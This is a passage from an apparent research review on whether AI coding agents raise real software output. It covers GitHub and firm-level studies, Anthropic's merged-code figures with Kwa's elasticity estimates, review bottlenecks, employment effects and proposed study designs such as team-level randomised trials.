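| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits autocomplete well, which is expected because its numbers were chosen to do so. For supervised agents, it predicts much smaller gains than developers had. Demirer and colleagues take this to mean that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised commits by 34% and pull requests by 72%. If they had only supplied more code for people to turn into pull requests, the gain should have been smaller for pull requests than for commits.

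The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate, which Demirer and colleagues call only suggestive. It comes from fitting two numbers to five results from 2022, on the assumption that both numbers are the same at every stage. After people adopted Docker, lines of code rose by 183%, commits by 23% and releases by 12%, which is close to the autocomplete pattern. Docker doesn't write code, so gains can shrink steeply between lines and releases even when there isn't a surge of machine-written code for scarce reviewers to handle. The shrinking gains are therefore consistent with human bottlenecks but are not strong evidence for them.

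### When people or AI do more of the later work

The formula assumes that effort at the later stages stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues made this assumption because a model in which developers rearrange their time has no simple solution. It is a strong assumption, since a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

If effort at the next stage is multiplied by $E$, the model gives

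$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

With 8.4 times as much code and the same $\sigma$ and $\theta$ as in the worked example, doubling the effort raises output by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.26. Twice as much reviewing would raise output far more than any amount of additional code. The formula gives the same result whether the extra effort comes from people who used to write code or from an AI reviewer. If AI also multiplied effort at every later stage by 8.4, releases would rise 8.4-fold too.

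The 26% ceiling applies to AI that only writes code. Extra pull requests have two more stages to pass through before release, while extra code from autocomplete has five, and a modest improvement near the end can increase releases more than a huge one at the beginning. The gain is still limited if people must review each piece of AI work, because the work done at that stage can then grow only as fast as reviewing speeds up. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more of the later work.

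Firms can also address the bottlenecks without waiting for better AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that the bottlenecks come from ways of working that predate AI. Demirer suggests smaller teams and moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

The model holds effort fixed, but the developers in the data could change how they spent their time, and releases still rose by only about 20%. Some may have been unable to shift time to reviewing and publishing, since an occasional contributor can't make a busy maintainer read faster. Others may have taken the saved time off. The typical agent adopter had been making two or three public commits a week, which suggests that many weren't doing this work full-time. An employee with 40 hours a week to fill might respond differently.

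Better models seem to have increased coding. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on commits was fairly stable in the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November.

It's less clear that better models get more work merged. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and its users had to go back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that developers' merge rates barely changed. Starting to use an agent had raised merged pull requests far more than switching to a better model did. This would be expected if review were the bottleneck, but the period was short, and some of the work merged during it was probably finished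 before the cut-off.

### More new apps, but no more use

If developers publish more software, it should show up where people go to find it. Activity on GitHub has certainly grown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports about one billion commits on GitHub in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year.

Demirer and colleagues collected monthly records from four marketplaces, and the number of new programs rose in three of them. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps had fallen for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, but then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

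Total use of the new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on the App Store and by downloads elsewhere. The totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new apps with hardly any users went up. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025, and for Chrome extensions the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

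Demirer and colleagues probably go too far when they conclude from the rising shares that people are not switching to new apps that suit them better. Suppose the number of new apps doubled while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. For every 100 new apps before, there would now be 200, and the number reaching ten ratings would rise from 21 to 28. A third more apps would have found a small audience, even though most of the additional ones found almost nobody. A few hundred people with an app that suits them exactly could gain a lot without noticeably changing the total.

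The flat totals have two possible explanations, and the data don't show which is right. The new apps may be worse. AI makes it easy to build something good enough to publish, but developers still have to test it, polish it and adapt it to what users want, and many may not bother. Or the apps may be as good as before, but users have limited attention and search pages have limited space, so more apps share the same number of downloads.

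Better agents could solve the quality problem by doing the testing and polishing, but if the problem is users' limited attention, they would produce more good apps that nobody finds. Both explanations could be true of the same app store.

The figures cover only new apps, so they would miss any improvement that AI brought to existing ones. Three months is a short time for an unknown app to find users, and ratings and downloads are weak measures of how useful an app is. Software that businesses sell to each other or build for their own use mostly doesn't appear in these stores, so evidence on it has to come from firms.

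### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Data from one company suggest a much larger gain. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged.

Anthropic's eightfold rise is calculated differently from the 8.4-fold rise among GitHub developers who used supervised agents. The GitHub figure averages individual developers' percentage changes, and the most active tenth wrote about 3% fewer lines after adopting agents. Anthropic's figure is total merged code divided by the number of contributors, so an eightfold rise means a far larger increase in the amount of code. That code had also passed Anthropic's review, though part of the review is now automated.

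Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower than that.

In a July 2026 note, Kwa, lead author of METR's first paper on time horizons, estimated what the eightfold rise implies about researchers' total output. The estimate assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, that AI helps them only with coding, that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, and that researchers divide their time between coding and other work in whatever way produces the most research.

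In the simplest version, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. If code output is multiplied by $M$ and coding used to take a share $\beta$ of the time, total output is multiplied by

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

Kwa then varied the elasticity from 0.5 to 2, and the result only moved between 2.75 and 2.91. This is because the amount of code people produce depends both on how fast they can write it and on how useful more of it would be. If code and other work can't easily replace each other, researchers have little use for extra code, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. Coding that fast would raise their output by freeing a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers spend more of their time coding. The two effects almost cancel out, partly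 because the rise in code happens to be about eightfold.

The same reasoning led Kwa to rule out an elasticity far below 0.5. At 0.3, agents would have to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. Kwa's argument does not refute the GitHub estimate of 0.25, because it assumes that people can move their time freely and because the two numbers describe different pairs of inputs.

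### Why the two approaches disagree

The two calculations can give very different answers from the same starting point. The table shows how much total output grows when the amount of code increases eightfold, if code has a starting weight of one half and there is a single step from code to output. In the middle column, time spent on other work stays the same, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues. In the right-hand column, people move their time to wherever it is most useful, as in Kwa's model.

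| Elasticity of substitution | Time on other work fixed | Time free to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

At an elasticity of 0.25, letting people move their time raises the result from 1.26 to 2.47. Other work goes from half of the week to nearly all of it, which almost doubles the scarce input. If time can move, the elasticity makes little difference. If it can't, the elasticity makes a great deal of difference. The assumption about saved time is therefore what mainly separates the pessimistic calculation from the optimistic one. (Having five steps between code and release instead of one makes the pessimistic calculation gloomier still.)

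At an elasticity of 1, the columns agree, because people would choose to keep half of their time on coding anyway.

Neither column is quite realistic. Employees with full-time jobs will use the hours they save, and a research company usually has a long list of experiments to run. But managing the agents can also take up the saved time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff there would need half of their week to read everything their agents produce.

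The other weak point is the assumption that new code is as good as old code, which people at METR disagree about. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, the ten who finished tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, and together the two adjustments give a gain of 1.84 to 2.08.

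Some of the new code may also come from Cadillac tasks. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the connections between a project's tasks. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who also worked on METR's developer trials, thinks a doubling of researchers' output is plausible but objects to drawing so strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Under the simple formula, a 2.5-fold rise in code gives a gain of only about 1.6.

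Kwa's best answer to the point about length rests on timing. By the end of 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level. The later rise from 2.5 to eight times therefore can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with longer AI code, unless the AI's code itself got much longer. The timing does not rule out growth in code that nobody much needs. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, which could be too low if AI also speeds up work other than coding.

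Even if researchers' output has more than doubled, Anthropic's research is not necessarily moving twice as fast, because experiments also require computing power. Using weights suggested by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa calculates that a 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output would make research overall about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic provides a partial check on Kwa's figure of 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Kwa's 1.8 is within the range, but so is 1.2, which is closer to the gain in the GitHub developers' releases.

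## Output and employment at firms that use coding agents

Most employed developers work on private code, which public GitHub data don't include. Chen and Stratton studied private work using records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their study covers about 300 million events, such as commits, resolved issues and meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

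The study compares changes in output at firms that adopted AI tools with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or never. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because adoption dates depended partly on how long steps such as legal and security approval took.

### More code and a little more finished work

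After firms adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants had raised commits by 9% but had no statistically significant effect on lines of code or pull requests.

Resolved issues and completed projects rose by no more than 12%, and the rise was not significant. The count would have hidden some growth if issues had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each one. The average predicted time did not change. This check could still miss improvements in how well developers did the same work. Jellyfish suggests that some of the saved time goes into extra testing, more thorough reviews and tidying up old code, work that customers may never see as new features.

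Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article, gives the August figures on code review. Average review time rose by 49% and comments per pull request by 35%. Reviewers asked for changes on about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%, though pull requests did not get significantly bigger. So reviewers had more drafts to read, and a larger share seemed to need work.

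The 35% rise in review comments per pull request could have causes other than worse drafts. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that, after AI-generated code had caused outages, new rules required senior approval for it. AI review tools also wrote 23.3% of the review comments. If the rise includes those comments, human comments per pull request may have risen by only about 4% ($1.35 \times 0.767 \approx 1.04$).

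In November, Chen and Stratton revised the study with data up to August 2026, and the main result changed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 655 firms and finds 44% more lines of code, 35.7% more pull requests and 13.7% more resolved issues. The 13.7% is only borderline significant, but it is higher than the August version allowed for. The best estimate is now that firms that use agents finish somewhat more work. The pass-through from pull requests to resolved issues, meaning the share of the gain at the first stage that reaches the second, is about 38% (13.7/35.7).

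Better agents may explain the change, since several came out between March and August. But the set of firms also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of better agents.

The revision also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Firms evidently move some of the saved time to later stages, as Kwa assumed in the calculation for Anthropic. Even so, pull requests took 56.1% longer to get approval. One reason may be that 82.8% of reviews come from people who already know the code, and a firm can't quickly hire more of them.

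In the August version, agents had no detectable effect on employment. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total headcount, which Chen and Stratton took from LinkedIn. For engineers, the estimates rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so an average loss of 10% would still fit the data. Agents had also been widely available for only about a year by March 2026, and firms can take longer than that to change their headcount.

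### A company that set out to double its output

The largest gain comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

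The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold rise. Some of that rise came from changes that affected everyone at the company. When He and colleagues compared AI users only with coworkers in the same calendar month, the gain was 1.46-fold, which they treat as their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. But productive developers tend to use AI more, so some of that growth may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

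The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, though some of the fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality, but that share would not reflect undiscovered bugs or code that will be hard to maintain.

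Few firms offer such good conditions for AI. Developers had no limit on AI spending, and the average Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests a month, that is about $19 per pull request. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was only 12%, which could be due to chance. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

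### Microsoft's engineers and public code

Microsoft's use of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI rose sharply in January 2026. Developers run both of these command-line agents by typing instructions in a text window. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) compared engineers who used either tool in the first full week of January with engineers who never used them. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted from this comparison (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance.

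Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% comes on top of anything those had added. Engineers chose whether to adopt the new tools, which could bias the result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, so the adopters do not seem to have been pulling ahead already. That test can't rule out another cause that began in January, such as a busy period before a product launch. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

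*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in public code. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Experienced developers gained, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

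Much of the AI's code probably replaced code that people would have written anyway. For example, if output rose from 100 functions to 103.6 and AI wrote 29% of them, or about 30, people would have written only about 74. The real figures can't be combined this neatly, because the 3.6% measures code contributions, not functions. But a high share of AI-written code is compatible with a small rise in output.

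### Why the results differ

| Who the study followed | Latest tools covered | Output counted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of public code | Before most 2026 agents | Code contributions | 3.6% |
| Engineers at Microsoft | April 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% |
| Developers at the company with a target | April 2026 | Pull requests | 46% |
| 718 firms | March 2026 | Pull requests | 23% |
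| 718 firms | March 2026 | Resolved issues | Not significant |
| 655 firms | August 2026 | Pull requests | 35.7% |
| 655 firms | August 2026 | Resolved issues | 13.7% (borderline) |

The studies' estimates differ less when they use the same measure of output. Chen and Stratton's August estimate for pull requests (23%) almost matches Microsoft's (24%). Chen and Stratton's low figures are for resolved issues, which neither Murphy-Hill and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured. The company that doubled its pull requests may have delivered twice as many features or only a few more.

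Studies of individual engineers can show larger gains than studies of whole firms. If 60% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each opens 40% more pull requests than before, the firm's total rises by only 24%, assuming all the engineers started at the same level. Firm totals also reflect the coding time that colleagues lose to reviewing the extra pull requests. In a study of individuals, those reviewers may be in the comparison group, and their lower output would then make the adopters' gain look larger than it is.

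The tools also improved quickly. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) covers open-source projects up to November 2025. Agents raised commits by 36% in projects with no trace of earlier AI coding tools, but by only about 3% in projects that had used them, an increase that could be due to chance. A few months later, Microsoft's engineers clearly gained from agents even though they had used AI tools for years. Better agents could explain the contrast, but so could the differences between a large company and volunteer projects.

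Pressure from management seems to have had a fairly small direct effect. Output at the company with the doubling target rose only about 10% after the announcement, not counting the gain linked to AI use. Developers who never used AI faced the same target. But the pressure may have had an indirect effect by leading people to start using agents and the company to change how it reviewed code.

### Could AI remove the review bottleneck?

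If human review limits how much work firms finish, the small gains in finished work could be temporary, because AI can also review code. The company that He and colleagues studied greatly expanded its use of AI review. Its pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI reviewed about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% by the end. Over the same period, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

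Human review therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how much code a firm can merge. It is less clear that AI review protects code quality. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, code complexity rose by 35% to 43% after the projects adopted agents. In some cases, complexity had begun to diverge from that of the comparison projects before adoption, so agents may not have caused all of the rise. But complex code slows later changes, and counting reverted changes would not measure that slowdown.

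Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI code review tools, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. The results therefore describe firms that still depend on human reviewers, and provide little evidence about what would happen if AI did most of the reviewing.

Some organisations now review code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests that used AI as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no detected AI use. Lighter review gets code merged sooner, but someone may later have to fix code that nobody fully understood.

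Agents could also relieve reviewers by writing better drafts. In Chen and Stratton's model, poor drafts are one way that AI creates the bottleneck, and adding reviewers does not improve the drafts. According to Woodruff, the November version simulates possible outcomes by 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%.

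Those simulations show how much review matters in the model, but other work could become the bottleneck instead. Jellyfish lists gathering requirements, design decisions and coordination between teams among the causes of delay in software work. The dental software firm could approve its invoice code instantly and still have to wait for clinics to explain what they want from refunds. The evidence supports the objection for merged code, but nobody has yet shown that a firm finishes far more software after it hands most of its review to AI.

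### Software that customers build for themselves

A bookkeeper at a dental clinic might use an agent to build a tool that splits invoices. The tool would not appear in any company's sales or list of resolved issues, so these measures could understate how much software AI produces.

Malo and colleagues looked for signs that customers are replacing bought software in this way. They cite a McKinsey survey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents reported skipping at least one purchase. The survey doesn't show how much those respondents would have spent. Purchased software has taken a growing share of US investment, and installations of the commercial programs that Malo and colleagues tracked have risen. Customers may be building small tools while buying more software overall, but there is no sign yet of a broad move away from buying.

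Suppose the clinic pays $1,200 a year for an invoicing tool. The bookkeeper builds a replacement in ten hours, at $50 an hour, and running it costs $200 a year. The clinic saves $500 in the first year and $1,000 a year after that, if the tool works and needs no major repairs. Recorded sales would fall by $1,200 a year, even though the clinic has as much useful software as before and pays less for it. If no suitable product had existed, the clinic would have gained a new tool without changing recorded sales.

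Sales can therefore be a misleading measure of software output, but this doesn't explain why so much of the extra code at Chen and Stratton's firms fails to become finished work. If a bookkeeper's code never enters the engineering team's records, it is missing from the counts of both pull requests and resolved issues. When a firm's own engineers build a replacement for a product the firm used to buy, they would normally record that work as an issue, and the study would count it.

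### US employment and productivity

Software employment in the United States has kept growing. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, reports a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out in 2022. But *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve working paper, finds that employment in programming-heavy occupations has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT's release, and that slow growth in the industries that employ programmers does not explain the slowdown. AI is one possible cause. Another is that firms hired unusually many programmers during the pandemic and then needed fewer new ones.

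Employment figures can't show how much AI has raised output, because AI affects hiring in two opposite ways. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) explains that higher productivity reduces the labour needed for a given amount of software, while producing more software requires more labour. If every developer produces 20% more and customers want 20% more software, employment stays the same, as it would if AI had no effect.

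National productivity is an even less precise measure. Software developers make up less than 2% of US workers. If AI raised their output by 20% in a year, national output would rise by only about 0.3%, or somewhat more because developers earn more than average. Ordinary economic swings can easily hide a change of that size, and the national figure also includes AI's effects on every other job.

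## Studies of software labour that would settle the question

Existing data fit both modest and very large gains from AI, partly because few studies set out to measure the quantities needed to predict software output. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on progress in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones built this model for research, but it also suits software because both combine many tasks into one result.

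### Three quantities to measure

The share of tasks AI takes over can matter far more than its skill at each one. In one of Jones's examples, a third of the budget initially goes to machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Even if AI became infinitely productive at everything it did, taking over a quarter of the tasks that people do now would make progress at most four times as fast. Taking over 90% would raise the limit to 225 times. Jones suggests that extremely capable AI could speed up software design enormously because nearly all of that work is thinking, but this would not follow if developers spend much of their time waiting for bookkeepers to say what they want.

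Jones measures AI's productivity advantage at a task as the number of correct results it produces per dollar, divided by the number a person produces per dollar. A benchmark score leaves out both costs. It is also a simple average, which suits an exam, where a wrong answer loses only its own marks. In software, one error can make the whole result useless, as when an invoice has a good layout but the wrong tax. Jones therefore thinks that scores for such work should give more weight to the weakest results.

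Researchers can measure bottlenecks by varying the amount of one kind of work in a project and measuring how much output changes. A 2019 study that Jones co-wrote did this for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, using differences between the people on each team. Its result for the median field corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5, twice the rough estimate for public code on GitHub. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on software teams.

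| Quantity | Existing evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Types of work at 500 firms; developers' opening requests to agents | The share of working time that goes on well-specified requests |
| AI's productivity | Benchmarks, trials with developers, tests on freelance jobs | The full cost of an accepted result, starting from the original request |
| Strength of bottlenecks | Public code, review times at firms, code output at Anthropic | What happens when a team gets more reviewers as well as better agents |

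Some of the missing numbers would be easy to collect. Kwa (2026) shows that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic fits a wide range of elasticities, but each implies that researchers spend a different share of their time coding. If they used to spend half their time coding, they would now spend 17% at an elasticity of 0.5, 50% at 1, and 83% at 2. A survey of how they spend their time could therefore narrow the range a lot, as long as they divide their time sensibly.

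AI companies already have much of this information. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and drew on staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees, according to Lorica. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

### 187 measures of productivity

There are many studies of AI and developers, but their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five.

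Even studies of time differ in what they measure. Some report minutes, some a percentage change, and others developers' ratings of their own speed. One study may measure the time until a reviewer approves a change, and another the time until a maintainer merges it. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare such studies only on whether AI saved time, not on how much.

Results based on developers' perceptions were also more often positive (71%) than those based on objective measures (55%). Survey wording may explain part of the difference, because a developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made things worse. These percentages are only a rough guide, because some studies contributed several results.

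Studies also differ in which factors they discuss as possible explanations for their results, such as the developers' experience. Of the 27 studies that explicitly measured productivity, 15 discussed such factors. Wittig and colleagues counted 44 different factors, but the median study discussed only one. METR's first trial alone accounts for 21 of the 44. Three-quarters of all the studies collected their data on a single occasion, so they could not have recorded defects that turned up months later.

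New studies would be much easier to combine if they all recorded the human hours from request to release, the total cost, whether the requester accepted the work, and the hours spent on repairs over the following year. Four studies that shared these measures could fill most of the gaps.

### A survey of requests as they first arrived

To estimate how much software work is well specified, researchers could pick 2,000 hours of developers' work at random, 40 from each of 50 organisations of different sizes and industries. For each hour, they would find out which request the developer was working on and recover its original wording from an issue, an email or the notes of a call. They would put hours not spent on a request, such as time in staff meetings, in a separate category.

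Sampling hours instead of requests gives long tasks their proper weight. Suppose a team receives 90 clear requests that take an hour each and ten vague ones that take 30 hours each. Then 90% of the requests are clear, but they take up only 23% of the time.

Two developers who know the project and two who don't would read each request and the supplied files, and separately write down what would count as a correct result. If all four agree, the request is well specified. If only the two who know the project agree, the request depends on domain knowledge. If those two disagree, someone still has to decide what to build. The study would measure the share of working time spent on each of these three kinds of request.

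Small studies have already used similar methods. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* used workday questionnaires in which developers recorded 445 tasks. *Demystifying Feature Requests* (2025) labelled ambiguous and incomplete requests in open-source projects, then compared the labels with developers' own readings. In one request, five developers flagged the words "nasty things" as vague, as the researchers had. Two developers suggested looking for similar requests in other messaging apps and in GitHub discussions, so vague wording doesn't always leave a developer stuck.

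If the well-specified share were near one half, and hours from the same organisation had a correlation of 0.05, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to narrow down how much a fast agent could add to total output.

The main weakness is that four readers can agree and still be wrong about what the customer wanted. Researchers could ask the people who made the requests, though some will have changed their minds since.

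### A randomised trial of whole teams

Companies sometimes randomise who gets an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba. For 17 days, a randomly chosen group supervised an agent on the chats it could handle, while the other workers handled all their chats themselves. Alibaba then gave the agent to everyone.

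A similar trial in software would remove a major doubt about the results from the company that set out to double its output. Developers there chose how much to use AI, and He and colleagues found that use of new models grew during the company's own roll-out, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

A software trial would have to last longer than Alibaba's. It would also have to assign whole teams instead of individuals, so that the comparison group doesn't lose time reviewing the extra code. Individual records are also unreliable, and *No Silver Bullets* (2025) points out that the tickets firms use to track work can miss mentoring, planning and pair programming, or credit joint work to one person. Measuring output by team would avoid crediting the wrong person, but it wouldn't capture work the tickets miss.

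Half of the teams would get the latest agents and a large budget for using them. The others would keep the previous year's tools and a small budget. For six months, researchers would follow every request from arrival to release, and then record defects for another year. Whoever made a request would rate its value before work began, so a team could not raise its total with trivial changes. The outcome would be the value of accepted, released work per human hour, including hours spent on later repairs.

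Studies should count both releases and repairs. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) distinguishes how fast teams propose changes from how fast trustworthy changes reach users. It also cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which organisations that used more AI delivered more but had less stable releases.

Developers' output varies a lot, so the trial needs many of them. Suppose the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.6, which means that a developer one standard deviation above the middle produces about 1.8 times as much as a typical one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference with the usual 5% test, each group needs

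$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.6^2}{(\ln 1.2)^2} \approx 170$$

developers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This formula treats developers as independent, but members of a team share a codebase and a manager. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' output, the number has to rise by a factor of

$$1 + (8-1) \times 0.1 = 1.7$$

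to about 290 developers, or 37 teams, in each group. The whole trial would need almost 600 people.

Smaller effects need much larger trials. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 1,060 developers in each group. If teams ignored the rules and the gap in AI use were only half as large as planned, the effect would probably shrink by about half, and the trial would need four times as many people. Researchers could roughly halve the number of developers needed by adjusting for how much each team produced the year before, if that output had a correlation of 0.7 with output during the trial.

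The trial could also measure bottlenecks if researchers gave extra reviewers to half of the teams in each group. Suppose the better agents double the amount of code, the extra reviewers double the amount of reviewing, and the two inputs have equal weight. If the elasticity is 0.25, either change alone raises output by 21%, but both together double it, even though two 21% gains would compound to only 47%. If the elasticity is 1, either change alone raises output by 41%, and both together double it, as two 41% gains would. A bottleneck would therefore show up as a combined gain much larger than the separate gains would suggest. Under the same assumptions as before, detecting this would take just over 100 teams.

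The main weakness is that the agents would be at least 18 months old by the time researchers finished counting defects. After six months, the researchers could publish the results on releases, but they would have to wait for the evidence on quality.

### Developers who refuse to work without AI

All the teams in this trial would have some AI, because many developers now refuse to work without it. These refusals made METR's follow-up trial unreliable, and the problem will probably get worse. METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. In February 2026, METR listed six other ways to study productivity.

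| Design | How it deals with refusals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people will accept a few days without AI | Too short for large projects |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to stop using AI | People choose when to use it, so comparisons may be unfair |
| Questionnaires and time-use studies | Nobody has to stop using AI | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
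| Fixed tasks | Developers can't hold back the tasks they want to do with AI | People can still refuse to take part, and the tasks aren't their own work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No developers take part | No measure of what people produce with AI |
| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | No reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse, and effects are harder to detect |

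In its November pilot, METR avoided refusals by giving everyone AI, but the 1.8-fold speed-up measures only the gain from switching from an older model to a newer one. If another trial showed that people worked 1.5 times as fast with the older model as with no AI, the combined speed-up would be 2.7-fold. Multiplying the speed-ups is valid only if both trials use similar tasks, and it also multiplies any errors. Someone would still have to run the trial comparing the older model with no AI.

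In its survey report, METR proposes actually taking AI away from some respondents, because the survey's question about giving up salary to keep AI for a month was hypothetical. For example, each person could name the payment they would want for a month without AI, and researchers could then draw a random offer. Anyone offered at least their price would take the money and work without AI.

People would then have a good reason to answer honestly. Among people who named the same price, chance would decide who worked without AI, so comparing their output would be fair. The median respondent valued a month of AI at 29% of salary, or $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month, so most people would not be too expensive to include. The heaviest users might still ask for more than any study could pay. METR also suggests asking employers for their price.

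### The same requests for people and AI

To compare AI with developers directly, researchers could take 400 requests from the survey, including vague ones, and give each to three parties: employees who know the code, contractors who don't, and an AI system working alone. Each party would get $2,000 per request to cover wages or computing and the time the requester spends answering questions. The budgets would total $2.4 million.

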